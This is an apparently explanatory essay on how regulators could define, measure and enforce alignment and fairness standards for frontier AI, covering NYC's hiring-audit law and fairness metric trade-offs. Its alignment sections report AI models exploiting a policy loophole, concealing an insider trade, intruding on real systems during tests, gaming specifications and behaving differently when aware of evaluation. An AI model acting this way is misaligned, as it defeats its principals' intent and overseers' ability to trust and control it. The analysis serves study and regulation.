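# Setting enforceable alignment and fairness standards for frontier AI models across jurisdictions

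## What a rule must settle before "aligned" or "fair" can be enforced

Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, write, program, answer questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines them as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That definition is hard to apply to a model nobody has trained yet, so lawmakers have tended to rely on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. These thresholds serve as a first filter, because computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

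Many governments want frontier AI models to be aligned and fair. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers, its users and the law intend, including when nobody is watching. Fairness is treating people or viewpoints without unjustified differences. No regulator could enforce either definition as it stands, because a rule must first settle what is intended and which differences are unjustified. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides alignment into specifying what behaviour is desirable and technically steering a system to comply. A regulator has to specify the behaviour and then check from outside whether the steering worked.

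### Two disputes

Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline whose policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings. In some runs, the model got around the policy by cancelling a booking and making a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In others, it upgraded the passenger to a cabin that allowed changes, then changed the flight. The benchmark counted only a refusal as correct, so the model lost marks. Anthropic called the result "nuanced" because the model had helped customers in distress and kept to the letter of the policy while defeating its purpose.

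Whether this is misalignment depends on whose intention counts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines goal misalignment as meeting the letter of a request while violating its spirit or implicit constraints. The model failed by that definition, though the passenger would probably disagree. The choice also affects the score. Opus 4.5 got 70.1% on the original airline test and 87.8% on a version in which Anthropic had fixed policy loopholes and other faults in set-up and grading. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out any path to a changed booking, the model stopped exploiting the loophole, so the drafting was at least partly at fault.

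The dispute about fairness is older than AI. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice harms one group more. For example, the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281* describes an employer that requires a high school diploma. The requirement is the same for every applicant, but it excludes more of one group if people in that group are less likely to have diplomas. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

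Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 has since made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation deleted it from the civil-rights regulations that bind recipients of its funds (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations*, Federal Register, 2026). The order's argument is that liability for outcomes pushes institutions into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits, and the department endorses its principle of "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". The department also relies on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), where the Supreme Court read Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination but assumed without deciding that disparate-impact regulations were valid. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replies in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally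 misunderstands the law.

Whether a fairness rule prohibits only disparate treatment or also unequal outcomes has large practical effects for AI. A hiring model that never receives an applicant's race can satisfy a ban on disparate treatment and still reject one group twice as often as another. Several formulas can measure that gap, but someone must first decide whether it counts against the model.

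### Six questions for one sentence

A standard that a regulator can enforce has to answer six questions:

1. What exactly does the key word cover?
2. How does anyone measure it?
3. Where does the threshold lie?
4. What evidence counts?
5. Who assesses it?
6. What follows a failure?

Take the sentence "models must not deceive users", to which few people would object.

The rule must first define "users". *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recalls an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, working as a trading agent under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed its reasoning when it reported back. If "users" means customers, the rule misses this case. "Deceive" is harder to define. A person who says something false by mistake has not deceived anyone, and it seems reasonable to give a model the same allowance. The online essay *Should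 unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* accepts that allowance for alignment in general, but argues that consistent, egregious misbehaviour should count as a failure if it comes from a tendency to form false beliefs against the evidence. Applied to deception, this would catch a model that reliably comes to believe convenient falsehoods, which a definition limited to knowing lies would miss.

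To measure deception, testers can place a model in situations where lying would be advantageous and count how often it lies, but that count is easily changed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that trivial changes of wording make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Models also show evaluation awareness, which means they recognise when they are being tested. In Anthropic experiments collected in notes to *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, suppressing the internal signals of that recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 8% to 17.5%. A standard has to specify which of those figures is the model's score.

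A rule must also set a threshold. In the same notes, the rate of deception for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, stays below 2% even with the signals suppressed, a rate described there as both low in absolute terms and somewhat concerning. Current law does not settle which description should apply. Levy and Perl find that no major framework puts a number on acceptable risk, whereas in aviation a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions under which it applies, and that engineers then verify that systems meet it. This seems right, because it keeps a value judgement out of the hands of the people running the test.

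Lower limits take more trials to verify, however. If a model deceives with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true rate lies below *p*, a tester needs roughly 3/*p* trials without a failure. That is about 150 trials for a limit of 2%, 3,000 for one in a thousand and three billion for aviation's figure. The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Levy and Perl's method estimates how often small random changes to an input produce a wrong classification, and they demonstrate it on an automatic braking system. Open-ended conversation is harder to test because there is often no agreed list of right answers.

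A rule must settle what evidence can show that a model is misaligned. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests which the prompts described as simulated. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model), relying on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the targets as simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic called the same conduct misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers had re-run one model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such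 strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote. This problem also affects a rule against deception, because an assessor should not trust a deceptive model's account of itself. The alternatives are to test the model's conduct under altered conditions or to examine its internal activity, though examining internal activity gave Anthropic only weak indications.

Anthropic assessed its own models both times, then signed an agreement for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, to conduct an independent investigation. A developer has the fullest access to its models but also the strongest motive to be lenient. A government institute or a hired auditor has more distance and usually less access, and a court relies on the evidence the parties bring.

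A rule must also specify consequences. Schuett and colleagues distinguish sanctions for past breaches from controls that apply in advance. Sanctions include fines, liability and removal from the market, while advance controls include licences, compulsory insurance and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). The choice of consequence affects how precise the rest of the rule must be. If failing a deception test leads only to a published note, a rough definition of deception is enough. If failure takes a product away from millions of customers, the developer's lawyers will contest the definition, the test conditions and the assessor's competence.

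### Outcomes and processes, rules and principles

An outcome standard sets a result the model must achieve, such as a rate of deception below a specified limit, while a process standard sets steps the developer must take, such as testing for deception and documenting the results.

Outcome standards address what the public cares about, but they depend on tests that predict how a model will behave outside the test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics that connects the two. No comparable theory connects a model's benchmark score to its behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

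Process standards avoid the need for such a prediction, but they don't directly govern how a model behaves. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, governs how a company organises itself, not how a deployed model behaves. A developer could complete every required step and still release a deceptive model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats the EU's AI Act as a clear example of process regulation and finds it both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. For instance, a developer must document known bias risks in its training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using the model in Frankfurt will differ from those in London.

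Aviation uses both outcome and process standards. The one-in-a-billion figure is an outcome standard, but nobody can fly the three billion test hours needed to confirm it. Much of the assurance therefore has to come from DO-178, which prescribes a fully traceable development process for airborne software.

A separate choice concerns precision. Schuett and colleagues illustrate it with driving: a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. (Some scholars use "outcome-based" as another name for principle-based regulation, but a standard can be precise or vague about outcomes and about processes alike.) For deception the combinations look like this:

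| | Outcome standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | The model deceives in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of a named test | The developer runs a named deception test before each release and files the results |
| Broad principle | The model is honest with users | The developer takes reasonable care to find and reduce deception |

Rules give developers certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date, cover some harmless cases, miss some harmful ones, and can be gamed. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker cheated on diesel emissions tests. With AI, both the developer and the model may game the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tasks in which models could score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model tested did so at non-negligible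 rates in most of the eight settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning, a standard part of current training, raised the rate substantially.

Principles last longer than rules and leave room for better safety methods, but developers cannot be sure in advance that they comply, enforcement costs more, and regulators gain discretion that they may use arbitrarily. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Anyone who doubts that a thinly staffed regulator can stand up to a large developer has reason to want more rules from the start, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. Regulation can also move in the opposite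 direction. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and loosened them from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome.

### Who writes a standard, and what gives it force

Legislatures pass statutes, usually in general terms. Regulators add binding detail and enforce it. Standards bodies, which are mostly private associations, write technical specifications, and auditors check products or companies against them. Courts decide what the statute means and whether the regulator stayed within it. American courts have reviewed regulators more strictly since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that a statute has a single best meaning. The Department of Transportation used that decision to justify dropping disparate impact.

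A technical standard is voluntary until something else gives it force. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes the EU's elaborate system for giving standards force. A statute lays down "essential requirements", and the European Commission asks one or more of three standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write harmonised standards that turn those requirements into technical terms. The maker then checks that its product meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For some products, an outside "notified body", usually a private firm designated by a member state, must do the assessment instead. The maker then affixes the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU.

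Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"), while a company that takes another route must prove that it complies. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that such standards form part of EU law because of these effects. Government purchasing can have a similar effect. In the United States, an executive order and procurement terms made the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components, a de facto requirement (Wasi et al.).

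Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this standards and certification process can ensure fairness. Industry is the largest group of stakeholders at ISO, the international standards body, and private organisations supervised by EU institutions run the whole European process, from drafting standards to auditing. Their deeper objection is that violations of fundamental rights depend on context and a judge must determine them. If they are right, a certificate can show that a developer followed good practice on bias, but not that its system didn't discriminate against anyone.

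### More than one jurisdiction

A frontier model usually reaches users in many countries within days, and those countries disagree on the first of the six questions. According to Levy and Perl, European law focuses mainly on harm to individual rights. Chinese rules depend on a system's capacity to shape political discourse, and they require generative services to adhere to "core socialist values". American federal policy has shifted towards competitiveness, and there was no binding federal AI statute as of early 2026.

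The same system can therefore count as low risk in one place and high risk in another, and its developer repeats similar assessments in different formats. Wasi and colleagues expect this burden to fall hardest on small firms. Many regulators also deal with developers outside their territory. The EU applies its law to foreign companies that sell into its market. A smaller country can adopt the same rule, but its main threat is to block the product, which also deprives its residents of the model.

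Governments can reduce the conflict by adopting the same requirements (harmonisation), agreeing to accept tests or certificates issued in another jurisdiction (mutual recognition), or having federal law displace state law (preemption). Executive Order 14281 points towards preemption on fairness. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, it tasked the Attorney General with determining whether federal law preempts state laws that use the disparate-impact standard. Mutual recognition requires less agreement than harmonisation, since two countries can share a test result and still set different pass marks. It fails when governments disagree about what the test should detect. That disagreement now exists between states that hold employers liable for unequal results and the federal government, which wants to abolish such liability.

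## Fairness as a number: New York City's hiring audits and tests of language models

American regulators have measured fairness in hiring for longer than in almost any other field. Hiring is easier to measure than most fields because an employer makes one kind of decision about a countable set of applicants. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines told employers how to show that a selection procedure that harms one group more than another is still job-related and consistent with business necessity. They also included the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for deciding when an employer needed to justify a difference between groups.

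### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that the selection procedure harms the less selected group. If an employer selects 60% of the applicants in group A and 45% of those in group B, the impact ratio for group B is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. The employer would then need to defend the procedure as job-related, and it may still be lawful.

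Because the impact ratio compares only selection rates, it can miss large differences in rejection rates when almost everyone is selected. If a screening tool passes 99% of group A and 96% of group B, the ratio is 0.97, well above the threshold, but the tool rejects group B's applicants four times as often (4% versus 1%). When an employer is very selective, the ratio can fall below the threshold even though rejection rates are almost identical. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% give a failing ratio of 0.75, although the rejection rates are 98% and 98.5%.

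The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If an employer selects 12 of 20 applicants from group A and 9 of 20 from group B, the ratio is 0.75, but chance could easily explain the gap. If another employer selects 6,000 of 10,000 and 5,000 of 10,000, the ratio is a passing 0.83, but chance almost never produces a gap that large. The guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance alongside the ratio. Checking each hiring stage separately can also miss a disparity that builds up across stages, which matters more for software because employers often chain several tools together. Three stages with impact ratios of 0.9 each pass the rule separately, but their combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

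### An audit without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires published bias audits that use the impact ratio. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reports in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) that the city enacted it in December 2021 and that its rule took effect on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

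The law covers employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out their duties. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year and calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

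Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 has complied if it publishes that figure. The city's guidance, which accompanies the text in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other discrimination law still applies. The fines, up to $1,500 per violation per day, are for breaches of the duties to audit, publish and notify. The law is thus a process standard, and it leaves any response to the ratio to applicants, journalists and courts. This also gave employers a reason to avoid producing a ratio, since a low published one could help a plaintiff.

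The audit calculation can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. Many tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, but an employer with many applicants may interview only the top few per cent. For example, two groups of equal size might have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with group B's average a fifth of a standard deviation below group A's. The published audit would report only the impact ratio at the median, about 0.85, although the ratio among the top 5% of scorers is about 0.66.

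Employers also have considerable control over whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. If an employer has a language model rank applications and its recruiter gives the ranking the same weight as an interview, the employer can reasonably conclude that the law doesn't require an audit.

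### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The study calls this situation "null compliance". An outsider can't tell which explanation applies, so the study doesn't show mass disobedience. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure, or that employers with worse figures found reasons not to publish.

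Later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that, fourteen months after the law took effect, about 25 companies had filed audits. The city had brought no enforcement actions, though some employers had stopped using the tools. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

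Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing demographic data could conceal failures of the four-fifths rule. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the calculation leaves them out. Suppose 200 applicants from each of two groups state their race, and the tool selects 120 from group A and 100 from group B. The ratio of selection rates is 0.83, which passes. Suppose another 200 from each group do not state their race, and the tool selects 120 of those from group A and 60 from group B. The ratio for all applicants is then 160/240, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold, but an auditor could not detect this from the recorded data alone.

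The most damaging evidence about enforcement came from a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which covered the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, read policies and complaint records, and called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants. They then re-examined DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits.

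DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls made by the Comptroller's auditors never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. For the most part, DCWP had not used its own investigative procedures or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

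The gap between 1 and 17 reflects how the two reviews checked and is little evidence of how many employers comply. All 32 companies had already published something, so neither review covered employers who had published nothing, the group that matters most after the 2024 study. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it mainly responded to complaints. This is weak reassurance, because most test complaints were misdirected and an applicant who never receives a notice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

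DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures, stricter reviews of audits, demonstrations of the tools and monitoring of the annual deadline. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to build a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had listed.

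According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, the agency has since gained more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. Looking for violations on its own initiative would be a change for the agency, which declined to do so a year earlier.

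Federal policy has moved the other way. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicted with Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that on 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. Employers can still be held liable for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress put that liability in the statute, but they no longer have the EEOC's rule of thumb for predicting it.

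New York City's own rules define the impact ratio, so its audit does not depend on the federal rule of thumb. But Local Law 144 takes the race, ethnicity and sex categories that an auditor must compare from a report that large employers file with the EEOC. On the same day in December, the commission voted to stop requiring that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may have to write the categories into its own law.

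### Why fairness measures conflict

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group, but does not measure whether it selects the right people. Other measures compare how often the tool makes mistakes about each group. A tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, even when the data are complete and the auditor is competent.

Suppose we could know which applicants are able to do a job. Four quantities then describe a hiring tool's performance on one group:

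- The base rate, *p*, is the share of applicants who are able.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who are able.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of able applicants whom the tool rejects.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unable applicants whom the tool selects.

The able applicants whom the tool selects make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unable applicants, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the unable applicants whom the tool selects as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group who are unable, gives the false positive rate:

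FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If two groups have different base rates, and a tool has the same PPV and FNR for both, the formula implies that their false positive rates differ. The following example has 1,000 applicants in each group, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

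| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 500 | 200 |
| Able and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unable and selected | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An employer can defend this tool on the grounds that selected applicants from either group are equally likely to be able to do the job, and that it rejects the same share of applicants who can do the job from each group. A critic can reply that an applicant who can't do the job is four times as likely to be selected if they come from group A. That error benefits the applicant in hiring, but in Chouldechova's setting a false positive is a defendant wrongly labelled dangerous, so the same arithmetic means that one group suffers a serious harm more often.

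The tool also has an impact ratio of 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, because equal PPV and FNR make the selection rates proportional to the base rates. To reach 0.8 without changing group A's results, the employer would have to select 400 applicants from group B. At most 200 of them would be able, so the PPV for that group could not exceed 0.5. The employer could instead cut group A's selection rate to 25%, but would then reject at least half of that group's able applicants.

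The two exceptions are when the base rates are equal, so the formula gives both groups the same false positive rate, and when prediction is perfect, so there are no errors to distribute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). They showed that, except in those same two cases, no score can meet three conditions at once. A given score must mean the same probability in each group, people who turn out positive must have the same average score in each group, and the average score of people who turn out negative must also be equal across groups.

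These theorems show only that a law cannot demand every measure of fairness at once. A legislature can still regulate fairness by choosing one measure for each use, according to which mistake does the most harm. For a test that decides who gets a cancer scan, it might require equal false negative rates, because a missed case can be fatal. For pretrial detention, it might require equal false positive rates. American employment law long ago settled on comparing selection rates and allowing a defence of job-relatedness, a choice that Executive Order 14281 attempts to undo. Elected officials should choose the measure because, as the example shows, any choice leaves some people worse off.

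The formula assumes that *p* is known. Employers usually estimate ability from records such as past performance reviews. If managers marked one group down unfairly, the recorded base rate is wrong, and a tool can satisfy any of these measures according to the records while repeating the managers' bias. A rule based on error rates therefore has to specify how the employer determines who was able to do the job.

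### A model with no fixed task

An audit of a hiring tool can compare decisions across groups of applicants. A frontier model may rank an application in one conversation, then write a bedtime story and explain a tax form in others, so a tester has no single population to divide into groups and no single decision whose rates to compare. Often there is also no correct answer, and without one, false positives are undefined and the identity above does not apply.

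Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to see what is missing. Their definition of fairness has three parts: a harm or benefit *b*, morally arbitrary factors *s* (such as race) and morally decisive factors *d*, which justify different treatment. A system is fair if

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s′*, *d*)

for every value of *d* and every pair *s* and *s′*. In words, people who are alike in the respects that matter should face the same distribution of harms and benefits, whatever group they belong to. In hiring, *b* is selection. If *d* is the ability to do the job, the definition requires equal false positive and false negative rates. If nothing counts as decisive, it requires equal selection rates, which means an impact ratio of 1. Much of the quarrel over measures is therefore a quarrel over *d*.

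It's hard to say what *b* or *d* would be for a chatbot asked to write a story about a nurse. The person a stereotype might harm is often a reader or a member of the group described, rather than the user. Researchers have responded with many partial measures, and Truong and colleagues cite a survey that counted 15 based on generated text alone. Some count how often a model associates "engineer" with "he", some use a second model to compare answers after a change of pronoun, and others look for words on a list of slurs or stereotypes. The second model can itself be biased. In one case Truong and colleagues cite, toxicity measurements that did not account for dialect flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other speech.

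Even when the measure is fixed, the choice of prompt can determine the result. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts about people described as male or female and as Christian or Muslim, which gave four groups (or "slices"). The prompts covered four occupations and came in four families, each a plausible way to test for workplace stereotypes. The researchers also varied the wording and the randomness of the model's output, producing 3,200 texts in total. A program counted stereotype keywords, and the researchers flagged the model if the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded 5%.

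| Prompt family | Stereotype rate, worst group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% | Flagged |
| Continue a story | 23% | Flagged |
| List the facts of a workplace incident | 13% | Flagged |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% | Not flagged |

Two auditors could apply the rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions, because one who asked only for memos would clear the model, while one who asked only for stories would report a severe problem with every group. Vladimirova and colleagues also reran the same prompts, changing only the random seed, and the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

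The design implies 200 texts per group in each family, so the table's 4% and 6.5% correspond to 8 and 13 texts, a difference that chance could account for. The 23% corresponds to 46 texts, which chance could not plausibly explain. With samples this small, a model can also fail a "worst group" rule by chance. If its true rate were 4% for all four groups, and each text were independent, at least one group would exceed 5% in about 55% of such tests. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so the percentages are no guide to today's frontier models, but the dependence on prompts probably applies to them too. The paper cites similar findings for image generators, where replacing "a person" with "one person" in a prompt changed the demographic mix of the pictures.

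The 5% rule also measures the level of stereotyping, whereas most laws define fairness by the difference between groups. Averaged over the four prompt families, the groups looked nearly identical, so the same 3,200 texts would have largely met a rule that limits gaps between groups. A regulator would have to decide whether a model that stereotypes all groups equally is fair.

Models can also differ in how they refuse requests about different groups. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested requests for harmful content about particular groups and found that the rate and style of refusals differed by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. A lower refusal rate meant weaker protection for that group. Vladimirova and colleagues point out that many audits discard refusals as missing data and would not detect this disparity. A developer could then improve its fairness score by having the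 model refuse more often. Vladimirova and colleagues found almost no refusals in their own test, so the problem depends on the model and the subject.

They propose a "Fairness Card", a standard form on which a developer or auditor discloses the prompts, the groups compared, the treatment of refusals, the scoring method and the threshold. They want it to cover the product people use, including its safety filters, as well as the underlying model. The card would make two audits comparable without settling what counts as fair, but they acknowledge that a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look good. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the prompts itself, but it would have to keep some of them secret, or developers would train their models to pass.

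### Regulating the use or the model

The case for regulating a model's use is that a specific use supplies the population and the decision that a general-purpose model lacks. Once an employer uses a model to choose among applicants, the legislature can pick a measure of fairness. Existing law also applies to this use. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the Civil Rights Act tests an AI screener as it would any other, by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the EEOC, which had begun to apply the Act to such tools. Illinois has gone further and, since 1 January 2026, has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike Illinois's law, New York City's requires a report rather than prohibiting a result.

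New York City's experience is the best argument against relying on users alone. Thousands of employers must each work out whether the law covers them, and an agency with few staff must find those who got it wrong. Most employers cannot inspect or retrain the model they use, and its developer may replace it between annual audits.

Employer-by-employer audits can also miss a harm that arises when many employers use the same model. If five employers used unrelated tools that each wrongly rejected 20% of able applicants, an able applicant would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If all five used the same model with the same instructions, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. Each employer's impact ratio could be the same in both cases.

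A rule for the model would put the duty on the company able to fix the fault. It would also cover uses that employment and lending regulators never see, such as a chatbot that gives worse career advice to women. General alignment work may not address these problems, since developers usually train for average user preference. Vladimirova and colleagues note that a model can become more helpful on average while the gap for its worst-served group widens. But their own test results suggest that whether a model passes "in general" would depend mostly on the choice of prompts. The developer also doesn't control the employer's instructions or cut-off score, either of which can change who gets hired.

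On this evidence, the pass mark should apply to a particular use of a model, where people can say what counts as an error and who bears it. Developers should make the user's test possible by disclosing how they tested the model, reporting refusals by group, giving notice of changes and letting auditors run paired prompts that differ only in a person's group. Colorado's legislators and the drafters of a European standard on bias have had to divide responsibility in a similar way. This division leaves ordinary conversation without a pass mark. Regulators could require developers to publish results for a fixed set of common requests, such as career or medical advice, and add a threshold only where repeated tests with different wording produce the same result.

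## Alignment as evidence: what outside reviewers could confirm about frontier models

A fairness audit can name a decision, such as who gets an interview, and count the outcomes. The alignment failures that worry regulators most are too rare to count in that way, and a model might behave well for as long as anyone is testing it. A developer that wants to convince a regulator therefore has to make an argument, and it can draw on three kinds of evidence:

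- Capability evidence shows that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried.
- Safeguard evidence shows that people or software would stop it.
- Propensity evidence shows that it would not try.

Only propensity evidence, which shows what a model tends to do, is about alignment. Whatever its tendencies, a model is safe from carrying out a cyberattack if it is too weak to do so or if a reliable filter checks its every action. But capability evidence stops applying as models improve, and safeguards that contain one model may not contain its successor. Propensity evidence would be the most useful kind for the strongest models, but it is also the hardest to get.

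### Anthropic's claims and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three kinds. One section assesses the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe in high-stakes settings, and deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and another model that Anthropic labels Model 2. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Its main claims sort roughly as follows:

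| Kind of evidence | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Capability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Propensity | Expected harm from known misalignment is low; unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely; expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low |
| Safeguards | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated; from unknown pervasive misalignment, somewhat likely |

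Covert capability here means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior in almost every situation, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones.

Anthropic makes its weakest claim about its safeguards for the worst case, in which a model is misaligned everywhere and nobody knows. It considers it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe. A lot therefore depends on its claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so Anthropic has to combine them to support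 "very unlikely".

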